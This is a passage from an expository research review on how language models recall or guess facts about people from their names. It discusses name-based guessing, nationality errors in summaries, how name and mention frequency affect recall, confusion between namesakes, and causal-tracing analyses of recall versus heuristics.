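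Some of those 513 answers were surely guesses, but we don't know how many. BERT had stored at most the other 190 answers (19% of the total) if all 513 were guesses, and possibly 72% if none were. BERT with entity vectors got about 89% of the same deleted questions right, mostly without being given the names. Wikipedia evidently contains enough information to answer them, and BERT was also trained on Wikipedia.

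The people who remain are also atypical, because BERT doesn't connect their names with their own language or country. Many of those names will suggest a different language or country, as Daniel Ceccaldi's does. The filter therefore pushes g, the success rate of name-based guesses in the accuracy formula, well below its usual level. A score of 45.8% on the remaining questions is useful evidence that BERT had stored something about these people, but it isn't an estimate of how much BERT had stored about people in general.

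The filter uses BERT's own associations, so the remaining questions are hardest for BERT. KnowBert, a model that combines names with entity vectors, gave the same wrong answer as BERT for Ceccaldi, but filtering lowered its score on native languages only from 73.3% to 72.2%. KnowBert builds on a different version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, and may have guessed from names that the filter missed. A filter for testing a current model should use that model's own associations.

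Keeping all the questions and discarding answers that look like guesses would be less wasteful, but Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt that it works. In their invented population, they tested several ways of detecting false answers, including by the probability the model gave its answer and by its internal activations. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but most of them failed to reach reasonable precision when surnames predicted a person's attributes 90% of the time. Asking about invented people, as Saynova and colleagues did, avoids this problem because a model can't have stored facts about someone who doesn't exist.

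### Guesses that come from the question

BERT could also guess without using the name. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied BERT-large on the T-REx part of LAMA, where some answers are much more common than others. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22% on average, while BERT-large scored 30.4%.

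The researchers then built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with every answer to a relation equally frequent. The five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions, compared with 48% in LAMA. But BERT's five most frequent answers to each relation still made up 52% of its predictions, down only slightly from 58% in LAMA, and its score fell to 16.5%.

To find out where these favourites came from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well, leaving only a phrase such as "was born in" between two gaps. In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included. They concluded that the wording of a question largely determines BERT's range of possible answers, while the subject moderately influences which one it gives.

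BERT sometimes scored higher with a phrase that didn't fit the question. On where somebody had worked, it scored 11.0% with "used to work in" and 40.3% with "was born in". On citizenship, it scored zero with LAMA's own template and 43.6% with "returned to", so the zero in the nationality row of the table is very weak evidence of what BERT knew. Cao and colleagues found that the best-scoring phrases were those for which the answers BERT tended to give happened to match the most common answers in LAMA.

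LAMA-UHN doesn't remove guesses based on common answers. If BERT tends to answer "French" or "English" when asked about anyone's native language, it will be right about many people whose names give no hint. Some of the 20.2% that BERT-base scored after both filters must come from such guesses. Its score fell to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, but that probably understates its factual knowledge, because a test with equally frequent answers has more questions about obscure places and languages, which its training text covered less. WIKI-UNI also covers companies, cities and other subjects besides people.

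Cao and colleagues also gave BERT a relevant passage with the question. The passage helped mainly when it contained the answer or enough clues to reconstruct it.

### When the text states the nationality

Names can matter even when the text states the relevant fact. Ladhak and colleagues found nationality errors in summaries of Wikipedia biographies, although the opening paragraphs they used all state the person's nationality. They drew on biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries and tested 400 biographies with swapped names for each pair of countries.

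In one biography, the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard was replaced with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described him as a former athlete from France and a French champion. BART's summary included the claim that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". None of this was in the text, and the French mother seems to be a way of reconciling the Japanese name with the facts about France.

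Errors were most common with Asian names, but they also depended on the nationality given in the biography. BART called people with French names French in 5% of summaries of Americans' biographies and 51% of summaries of Japanese people's biographies. Across all European names, the error rate was about 6% for European and American biographies and 21% for Asian and African ones. BART evidently overrode a stated nationality more easily if it was Asian or African.

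Ladhak and colleagues also measured how well BART could guess nationality from a name alone, by having it complete sentences of the form "... is a citizen of ...". It was right for 71% of the Asian names, 55% of the European names, 35% of the African names and 14% of the names from the Americas. Across the 15 countries, this accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries, so the names that most help a model answer fact questions also tend to lead to the most errors when a text contradicts them.

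They offer three possible reasons why Asian names have such a strong effect. Texts in the training data may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways. Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each associated mainly with one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Or the spelling of some groups of names may be easier to recognise. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, though the second would also explain the low rate for names from the Americas, where many people have names of European origin.

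### What training changed

PEGASUS, another summarising model, made errors much less often, at rates of 4.6% for Asian names and 1.4% for European ones. It copied an average of 8.5 tokens in a row from the source, while BART copied two. When a model copies a phrase such as "a former athlete from France", the nationality in its summary comes directly from the source.

Copying is only part of the explanation. BART had learned to summarise from XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries that often contain details missing from the article. Ladhak and colleagues retrained it on the same collection using two methods that train fewer parameters. Training only small added modules, called adapters, cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7% and the rate for Asian names from 27.1% to 12.8%, even though BART copied slightly less. Training only the last layer cut the overall rate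 to 4.6%, but the summaries were worse and closer to the source. Training on cleaner collections of news summaries also lowered the rate.

None of these changes affected which countries had the most errors. With the cleaner collections, the correlation between guessing accuracy and error rate rose above 0.9. The training methods reduced how often BART relied on a name, but the associations remained in the model.

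*AdvSumm* repeated the test in 2025 on almost 72,000 altered biographies and found an overall error rate of 5.6% for its version of BART. Adding paraphrased training articles lowered the rate to 4.0%. The paper's own method lowered it to 1.8% but made the summaries somewhat worse. During training, this method alters the model's internal representation of each article in the direction that most damages the summary, so that the model learns to cope with small changes. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow many kinds of instructions, made the error in only 0.8% of its summaries without either remedy, and the paper's method barely lowered that rate.

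### Unexpected names in chat models

A question to a chat model can create the same conflict between name and text. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on short statements that paired common names with unexpected countries. Given "Li Wei lives in Russia, and Sergey lives in China" and asked who lives in Russia, Mistral-7B replied that Li Wei does not, because the name is of Chinese origin, and concluded that neither of them did.

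This is an extreme case, since the answer was in the prompt and the model rejected it because of a name. It is less clear how common such replies are. Mistral-7B and four other small models did poorly on this task in several of the 13 languages tested, and Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to the unexpected pairings of names and countries. But they deliberately left out expected pairings, such as "Li Wei lives in China", so we can't tell from the error rates how much of the difficulty came from the names rather than the models' weakness at reading languages such as Thai or Nepali.

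The same study has a similar test with famous people, but it measures how much models rely on stored facts about a person. When Llama-3-70B was told that George Washington lives in India and asked to answer from that fact, it responded instead that he had lived in the United States. The model was relying on what it had stored about Washington, and his name alone would hardly have been enough to place him there. Models made this kind of error most in English and French, where they also recalled facts best. A name can thus cause a model to depart from the text either by what it suggests or by whom it identifies, and an experiment that uses only famous names can't separate the two effects.

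### When the name belongs to someone else

By contrast, the origin of a bystander's name made almost no difference in the scenes that Liu and colleagues tested in January 2026. They took 1,742 facts from nine relations and asked about each one directly and then through a short scene. In one scene, someone finds a private letter that a well-known person wrote as a child, and the model has to identify the letter's language. Only the finder's name changes between versions of the scene.

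For the main experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT invent names and kept only those that never occurred in several very large collections of text. They then replaced the invented names with real ones, 25 female and 25 male for each of five languages. Accuracy rose for some combinations of model and language and fell for others, with no consistent pattern. In the English scenes, the largest gap within any model between names of different origins was 1.1 percentage points, in a version of Qwen that scored 80.1% with English names and 79.0% with Arabic ones.

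Gaps of this size may be due to chance. The scores are averages over nine relations, one of which has only 35 facts, so a single changed answer there moves the average by 0.3 points. But Arabic names had or tied for the lowest score in six of the nine models, which might be worth checking with more questions.

The scenes themselves, which required these models to work out whom or what a question was about, lowered accuracy far more than unfamiliar names did. The smallest Llama model named the right native language for 93.8% of people when asked directly and for 79.2% when asked through the letter. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on capital cities fell from 92.6% to 80.4%.

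This is consistent with Ladhak and colleagues' results, because the two experiments changed the names of people in different roles. BART had to describe the person whose name had changed, and nationality is natural to mention in a one-sentence description. In Liu and colleagues' scenes, the model has to identify the well-known person or the country in the text and retrieve a stored fact about that subject. The retrieval doesn't use the finder's name, and for most questions that name doesn't suggest a plausible answer either.

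Names might affect accuracy more in a few of the scenes. In one, a border official looks at a well-known person's documents, and the model must say which citizenship they show. It could conceivably confuse the official with the traveller. If the official's name lowered accuracy on those questions by five points, the average over nine relations would fall by less than 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues report only the averages for names of different origins, so such an effect could have gone unnoticed.

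In answer to their direct questions, Gemma-3-12B correctly named the native language of 98.5% of 130 people. It probably knew most of these answers, but the questions were not filtered for helpful names, so it may still have guessed some from the names, as Poerner and colleagues suspected of BERT.

### Renaming characters in a familiar story

The renaming experiment with the most recent models doesn't involve nationality. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand veiled insults in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In a typical scene, a consort warmly congratulates a pregnant rival while hinting that the emperor isn't the father. The model reads the scene and chooses what the speaker meant.

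Kang and colleagues renamed the characters in 508 of the questions but kept the dialogue and the characters' relationships. The score of Qwen3.8-Max, a 2026 model, fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 36.2% to 32.5%. After they trained the smaller model on expert explanations of scenes from the same drama, renaming no longer lowered its score, which was 63.4% with the original names and 64.1% with the new ones.

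The scene still contained everything needed to interpret it, so missing information can't explain a loss of almost ten points. The drama is famous, and Qwen3.8-Max's training data very likely included discussions of its plot. Replacing the names would keep the model from retrieving what it had learned about a character's schemes. Unfamiliar names may also have made the scenes harder to follow, though they did not have this effect on the trained model.

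## How the frequency of a person and of a name affects recall

Language models recall facts about a person more reliably if their training text mentions that person often. Some researchers showed this by counting mentions in the training text, while others used popularity on Wikipedia as a substitute for these counts.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They found these documents by running an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to Wikipedia entries, on 2.1 terabytes of text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of quiz questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about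 10,000 did.

The number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer is only a rough measure of how often the text states the fact. In a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. This count still predicted accuracy better than mentions of the subject alone. When subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy. A model may therefore get a famous person's birthplace wrong if few texts mention it.

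Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, which are easy to obtain. Their benchmark, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, such as occupation and place of birth. For almost all relations, models did better on popular subjects, and the correlation was strongest for the largest model, GPT-3 (roughly 0.4). Larger models did little better on obscure subjects. On questions about the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and GPT-3 scored 19%.

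Page views measure what people read, which may differ from what a model was trained on. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two for OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. The number of times that text mentioned a subject correlated strongly with the subject's Wikipedia popularity, but Wikipedia popularity was an unreliable proxy for mentions of little-known subjects, which models recall worst.

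Calderon and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recalled obscure facts much less reliably than popular ones, but had stored them almost as often. Kandpal and colleagues now seem to have been too pessimistic when they estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well.

### Guessing doesn't depend on fame

Questions about a subject's country were the one exception to this trend in PopQA, with high accuracy for popular and obscure subjects alike. Mallen and colleagues suspect that models were using clues in the names. Wikidata, the database behind the questions, uses this relation for places and organisations and has a separate one for people's citizenship, so most of these clues were probably in place names. The same reasoning applies to people, whose names often suggest a country too.

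*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* provides direct evidence that guesses from personal names work as well for rare names as for common ones. It grouped voters in Florida and North Carolina by how common their surnames were in the 2010 census. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified people whose surnames were missing from the census list as accurately as everyone else.

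In the accuracy formula, k (the share of answers the model has learned) is lower for more obscure people, while g (the success rate of its guesses) may be the same. If g is 0.7 and a model has learned 80% of the answers about famous people, it scores 94% on them, and about one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. If it has learned only 10% of the answers about obscure people, it still scores 73% on them, but 63 of those 73 points come from guessing. A test of nationality could therefore greatly overstate how much a model has learned about obscure people.

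### The same fact under different names

Most studies of frequency refer to each person by one name, usually the title of their Wikipedia article. A model might answer a question about Pelé correctly but fail when the same question uses his full name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing only the surface form, the string used to refer to a person or thing.

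The researchers took the alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who looks up "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" to the article on Stevie Wonder. Their dataset, RedirectQA, contains 15,888 pairs of questions about 14,672 facts. Both questions in a pair are about the same fact, but one uses the article title and the other uses a redirect name. The subjects include organisations and other things as well as people. The researchers tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o-mini.

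A pair counts as consistent if the model answers both questions correctly or both incorrectly. Two different wrong answers therefore count as consistent, though they provide little evidence of what the model knows. For this reason, Nishida and colleagues separated the pairs in which the model was right about the article title from those in which it was wrong.

All 13 models gave some inconsistent answers. Their answers were most consistent for spelling variants, such as "J M Coetzee" without the full stops, and least consistent for aliases and abbreviations. Common errors, including misspellings and wrong names such as "Christian Ronaldo", generally fell in between. Among aliases and abbreviations, initials were especially hard, while long versions of a name caused fewer problems, perhaps because they often contain parts of the usual name. Rewording the questions left this pattern largely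 unchanged.

In a preliminary test, the researchers added redirect names to PopQA and gave Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, 14,489 pairs. The model was right under only one of the two names in 23.7% of them. According to the published counts, it was right under both names in 4,285 pairs and wrong under both in 6,775. It was right under only the redirect name in 608, which leaves about 2,820 in which it was right under only the article title. When the redirect name replaced the article title, the model therefore lost about 40% of its correct answers and corrected about 8% of its wrong ones.

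In one of the corrected cases, Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a person's official name isn't always the best one for retrieving a fact from a model. That is plausible here, since match reports would have used the nickname. But the model may also have guessed both times from the names alone. Baseball is a reasonable guess for a man with a common Spanish name, because many Latin Americans play it professionally, and a nickname followed by a numeral is typical of Spanish football.

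Some of the errors look like guesses too. Pythia-12B identified David Guetta as a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back. It also answered "actor" for "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski. "Actor" may be its usual answer when it can't identify somebody, much like the habitual answers that Cao and colleagues found in BERT.

Aliases can also identify a person less clearly than article titles do. RedirectQA includes 977 redirects from surnames and 395 from given names. The researchers removed redirect names that matched the label of another Wikidata entry, but a surname on its own can still refer to many people. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from ambiguity about who is meant.

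### Counting the name and counting the person

Nishida and colleagues then asked whether a model stores facts separately for each name or once for each person. If it stores them per name, accuracy should depend only on how often the exact name in the question appears. The model would then answer questions about a famous footballer under a rare alias no more accurately than questions about an unknown footballer with an equally rare name. If it stores them per person, accuracy should depend only on how often the person is mentioned under any name, whichever name the question uses.

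They ran an entity linker on the text used to train Pythia and another family of models, and on a 10% sample of the text used to train OLMo 2. For every fact, they recorded two numbers:

- the person count, which covers all mentions of the subject under any name;
- the name count, which covers only mentions of that subject under the exact name in the question.

If a text mentioned a player 900 times as "Pelé" and 100 times by his full name, the person count would be 1,000 whichever name a question used, while the name count would be 900 for "Pelé" and 100 for the full name. Mentions of anyone else called Pelé would not add to either count.

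Both counts predicted accuracy in every model tested. For Pythia-12B and article titles, accuracy had a correlation of 0.244 with the logarithm of the person count and 0.197 with the logarithm of the name count. Both correlations are modest; the first means that the person count accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

The two counts also correlate with each other, because a person with many mentions usually has many under their main name. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one count predicts accuracy when the other is held fixed. With r for an ordinary correlation, P for the person count, N for the name count and A for accuracy, the partial correlation for the person count is

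(r_PA − r_NA · r_PN) / √((1 − r_NA²)(1 − r_PN²))

The subtraction removes the part of the relationship that the name count accounts for. The results for Pythia-12B imply that r_PN was about 0.83 for article titles. With that value, the formula gives (0.244 − 0.197 × 0.83) / 0.547, or about 0.15. The same calculation for the name count gives almost zero.

The table shows the published partial correlations for four of the ten models.

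| Model | Title: person count | Title: name count | Redirect: person count | Redirect: name count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

With article titles, the person count predicted accuracy and the name count added almost nothing to the prediction. If two people are mentioned equally often under their main names, the one with the higher person count is mentioned more often under other names. Those extra mentions were associated with more accurate answers to questions that used the main name, which is hard to explain if models store facts separately for each name.

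For redirect names, models usually did better when the person was mentioned more often, and also when the redirect name itself was more common. This result and the inconsistent answers are hard to explain if a model stores each fact once and retrieves it equally well from any name. The evidence is consistent with a person's names sharing some of the same stored knowledge, with models retrieving it more reliably from some names than from others.

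In OLMo 2, the name count became more important for redirect names as the models grew, while the person count became less important. This may be because larger models have stored facts about more people, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from failing to recognise an alias. Pythia showed no such trend.

These calculations cover only a small part of RedirectQA. Many names never appeared in the linked text, or the linker missed them. For Pythia, removing these names left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name, so the analysis omits the rarest aliases. When the researchers also removed redirect names with ten or fewer mentions, the person count still predicted accuracy for all models, but the name count remained significant only for OLMo 2.

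When asked directly whether two names belonged to the same subject, Pythia-12B recognised only a third of the true matches. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to matching and non-matching names, was 52.2%, barely better than chance. A model can evidently use an alias to retrieve a fact and still fail to confirm whose alias it is. However, Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions, so it may simply be bad at yes-or-no questions.

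### People who share a name

A common name can belong to many obscure people and one famous one. *Fame Bias* (Ji and Rzepka, 2024) gives the example of Michael Jordan, a name shared by nearly 4,000 people in the United States. Most training text that mentions "Michael Jordan" is about the basketball player, so the name's frequency does not help a user who asks about one of the others.

Shwartz and colleagues measured how strongly language models associate a first name alone with its best-known bearer. Given only the word "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 assigned a 70.8% probability to "Trump" as the next word. The probability rose to 99% after a phrase introducing a CNN report, and was still 34.1% when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

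Whether a model completed a first name with the surname of someone in the news depended on the context, the other people with that name, and the model's training text. "Marco" led to Rubio in the news sentence and to Polo in a sentence about a new biography. "Elizabeth" on its own did not lead to any one surname, although Elizabeth Warren was often in the news. It was one of the most common women's names in the country, so the model's training text mentioned many Elizabeths. After the phrase about a CNN report, the largest version of GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, completed 62% of the first names of people in the news with their surnames. The first GPT, which was trained on fiction, completed only 7%.

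These associations also influenced answers to questions about a text. The researchers wrote 26 short templates containing two names and swapped the names. For RoBERTa-large, trained on a standard set of reading questions, the swap changed 9.8% of the answers on average and 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary. It changed only 2.5% of the same model's answers after training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles in which names are interchangeable. Additional training on school reading tests reduced that to 0.2%. A model can therefore learn to ignore a famous namesake when the text contains all the information it needs. This training wouldn't help with a question about a real person, where the answer depends on whom the name refers to.

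Ji and Rzepka inserted the names of about 100 celebrities and 100 ordinary people into two tests. In one, the model chooses the better ending for a story, and in the other, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. In most cases, GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro became less accurate with any replacement name and did worst with famous ones.

Fame is only one possible explanation. A story about an everyday event becomes odd when its main character is Joseph Stalin, and a model might reasonably predict a different ending. Random strings such as "vipkp qixby" also changed the results, so the models seemed sensitive to unusual names in general. The statistics are also hard to interpret, because one model scored 83.78% on both the original sentences and one altered set, yet Ji and Rzepka mark that set as significantly different.

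*To Know or Not To Know* (2024) tested names with more than one meaning, such as those shared by a person and a company. Models tended to interpret a name as the meaning with the more popular Wikipedia page. They sometimes failed to give a founder's birth date because they interpreted the name as the better-known company.

A model can also combine several people with the same name into one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 subjects on Wikipedia, and had models write biographies for them. Some of the biographies mixed facts about different people. A checker that looks up one sentence at a time could approve such a biography, because each sentence could be true of someone with that name even though the whole biography fits no one.

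Such mistakes can persist when software collects a model's knowledge. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system that turns a model's answers into a database and tries to keep namesakes separate. In one error, the system merged Eleonora Gonzaga (1493–1550), the mother of a duke of Urbino, with a woman of the same name who lived a century later.

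*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a name itself can cause this confusion. It tested whether a Qwen model could tell if two records about historical people in the Mongol world described the same person, first from context alone and then with the names restored. With names, the model made 13 errors, all of which merged two different people. It had kept ten of these pairs apart when it couldn't see the names. In many cases, it treated two names as versions of one another without evidence, and in some it noted that the dates or family relationships conflicted but merged the people anyway. The names were still of some use, since the model correctly matched all 54 pairs that did belong together. But ten errors are too few for a reliable estimate of how often names mislead it.

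Facts about a less famous person can also be attached to a more famous one. The Juno Award-winning Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleged that an AI summary in Google's search results had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. Global News reported his explanation that the false claims came from articles about another man with the same surname. MacIsaac sought $1.5 million in damages but ended the lawsuit in July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). The summary drew on web pages, so this wasn't a failure of recall, but it shows that a model with access to current sources can still attach facts to the wrong person.

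Models can also mix up people for reasons unrelated to fame. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) used invented customers to test models that can edit customer records. When two records matched a search and the system returned the wrong one first, the models changed the wrong customer's account and revealed that person's data. Showing the models every match reduced both problems.

### Is frequency the cause?

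Frequency correlates with many things besides how foreign a name looks. English-language sources that mention people from seldom-covered countries may give little detail about them. These people's names may also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, as with Gaddafi and Qaddafi, which divides mentions of one person among several strings. A model could do badly on questions about such people for any of these reasons.

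Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters to test whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes a model to answer questions more accurately. They trained the first on a large collection of web text. For the second, they chose quiz questions with varying numbers of relevant documents and removed all of those documents from the collection, about 30% of it. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The models differed little on questions with few, because the first could hardly answer those either.

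This is good evidence that text connecting a subject with an answer helps a model learn the fact. The second model also had 30% less training overall, but that made it only slightly worse in general. The experiment doesn't show how a name affects recall, because the deleted documents contained both the name and the information. A model trained on the same documents with a rarer name in them might have learned the facts equally well.

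The researchers also tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But these people could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so the comparison shows that the questions were not hard to understand, not that people know more about obscure subjects. The researchers also counted only English documents for BLOOM, which had learned from many languages, so someone covered mainly in Vietnamese or Arabic would seem rarer than they were in its training text.

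Comparing equally famous people, known as fame matching, removes some of these differences between groups. RedirectQA goes further by asking about the same person under different names. Pelé's country, language and number of biographies stay the same whichever name the question uses, so they can't explain why an answer changes. Apart from any slight randomness in how a model runs, the change of name must be the cause.

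Differences in recall between a person's names may not be caused by how frequent each name is. An alias can also suggest a different nationality, fit more people or split into more tokens, and Nishida and colleagues did not control for any of these in their partial correlations. The count of a person's mentions across all names has a similar weakness, since people mentioned often under several names also tend to have longer and more detailed biographies.

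Invented biographies like those of Zucchet and colleagues would allow a better-controlled test. Researchers could train several models on identical facts about the same people and vary only how often each name appears. If a model answered less accurately with the rarer name, the difference would be due to frequency alone.

So far, the best evidence on the effect of rare names alone comes from tasks that don't require knowing anything about the person named. In experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Jeoung and colleagues, invented or rare names did not consistently affect accuracy. A rare name therefore seems to do little harm by itself, and any larger effect probably arises when the model has to use the name to recall a fact.

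## What happens inside a model when it guesses from a name

A model can reach the same correct answer by recalling a fact or by guessing from a name, but it may compute the answer differently in each case. Some researchers therefore study the intermediate numbers that a model computes. If those numbers differ between recall and guessing, researchers could use them to identify which correct answers come from stored facts.

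A language model processes text in layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 of them. The model keeps a vector for every token, and each layer updates these vectors with two kinds of component. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens and is the only way for information to pass from one token to another. Feed-forward components work on each vector separately. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector of the last token in the text. In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", that is the vector for "in", so anything the name contributes to the answer "Sweden" has to reach "in" through attention.

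### Two ways to trace an answer

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs the same prompt three times:

1. In a normal run, the researchers save the model's internal states and note the probability of its answer.
2. They add random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell whom the sentence is about. The probability usually falls.
3. They add the noise again but restore one saved state, such as the output of a feed-forward component at one token in one layer.

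If the probability recovers, the restored state carried information that the answer needed. The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer, which gives a map of where that information is. The share of the lost probability that one state brings back is

(P_restored − P_noised) / |P_normal − P_noised|

Suppose a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.8 in the normal run, 0.2 with noise and 0.5 after the researchers restore one state. Restoring that state recovers half of the lost probability.

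Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used in 2023, removes information instead of restoring it. The researchers stop the last token from attending to certain words, such as the name, in a block of neighbouring layers. If the answer's probability falls sharply, the last token was getting information from those words that it couldn't get elsewhere.

### Four kinds of prediction

Saynova and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-2 XL and to two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each model they built a dataset, called PRISM, with examples of four cases:

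- **Ordinary text.** The model continues a sentence from Wikipedia where the next word is not a name or a number, so no fact is at stake.
- **Guesswork.** The model completes a fact about a little-known subject, and its answer is among its top three for only one wording of the question.
- **Heuristics.** The model answers confidently about an invented subject, and the researchers can identify one cue that suggests the answer.
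- **Exact recall.** The model answers confidently and correctly about a better-known subject, and the researchers find no such cue.

The researchers took names for the invented subjects from an online generator and discarded any that matched a Wikidata entry. A confident answer about an invented subject must therefore come from the name or the wording of the question.

Three filters detect cues. One checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name. Another is a looser version of Poerner and colleagues' person-name filter. The last replaces the subject with "he", "she" or a similar word and checks whether the model still ranks the answer among its top ten. For example, GPT-2 XL called Balo Windhair, an invented person, a citizen of Canada, and the last filter flagged this answer as due to the wording.

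The filters miss some guesses. They found no cue in 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects, and exactly one cue in 8,352. The model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. These are clearly guesses from names, but the person-name filter misses them because it covers only cities and countries.

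Similar guesses may be among the examples of exact recall. One of GPT-2 XL's examples is that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore. Ong is a common surname there, and his Wikipedia page views were only slightly above the researchers' threshold of 1,000. GPT-2 XL's exact-recall set has only 191 facts, so a few dozen lucky guesses would matter.

### A dataset full of cues

Meng and colleagues based their conclusions about where models store facts on 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, their now widely used dataset. Saynova and colleagues ran their filters on these statements and concluded that 510 of the answers probably relied on heuristics: 335 on the statement's wording, 155 on the person's name, and 20 on both.

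Only 205 of the statements were about people and suitable for the name filter, which flagged name cues in 175 of them, or 85%. The paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts. In one of the flagged statements, GPT-2 XL correctly gave "Italy" as the citizenship of Giuseppe Angeli.

GPT-2 XL may have recalled some of the flagged answers rather than guessed them, as with the questions that Poerner and colleagues deleted. Of the 510 flagged statements, 172 were about subjects with few page views, where guessing is the more likely explanation, but the other 338 were about better-known subjects. So 510 is closer to an upper limit on the guesses that the filters can detect than to a count of actual guesses.

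### Where recall and guessing differ

When causal tracing was applied to exact recall, restoring the feed-forward output in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name brought back much more of the answer's probability than restoring it elsewhere. For heuristic answers, no position stood out, although the end of the name mattered somewhat more than in ordinary text. For guesswork and ordinary text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most.

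The cases also differed under attention knockout, which stopped the last token from attending to the subject. The table shows approximately how much this reduced the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer.

| Case | Example | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 7% |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 40% |
| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | almost none |
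| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 80% |

Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, the causal tracing map had a peak in the middle layers at the end of the name, as in the earlier research, and looked like a map of recall. Yet two-thirds of the examples had no such peak on their own. An average can mislead in this way because a strong peak in one group remains visible when the other groups have no equally strong peak elsewhere.

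These results support the claim that models retrieve facts in the middle layers at the end of a name. The peak was clearest in the examples most likely to involve recall and absent from ordinary text, where there was no fact to retrieve. But the results undermine the assumption that every correct answer comes from there. Some details of the earlier account may also describe guesswork. Geva and colleagues had found that early information from words outside the name was important, since blocking it caused a fall of 45%. Saynova and colleagues measured falls of 15 to 45% for exact recall and 50% for guesswork.

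Using only the tracing results, a small neural network correctly identified which of the four cases an example belonged to 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it correctly classified 180 of 250 examples of exact recall and misclassified 52 as heuristics. The network is far too unreliable to determine whether a particular answer was a guess.

The comparison is also confounded, because all the heuristic answers are about invented subjects and all the recalled ones are about real subjects with a fair number of page views. Some of the differences may therefore come from how a model processes a name it has never encountered, rather than from guessing. BERT's wrong answer about Daniel Ceccaldi was a guess about a real person who probably appeared in its training text, and PRISM has no category for such cases. A better comparison would use equally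 well-known real people, some with names that suggest the right country and some with names that suggest a wrong one.

### Why cutting off the name changes so little

Cutting off access to the name had almost no effect on GPT-2 XL's heuristic answers. This is puzzling because the model could hardly have answered "Japan" for Hirashima Hideyoshi without using the name.

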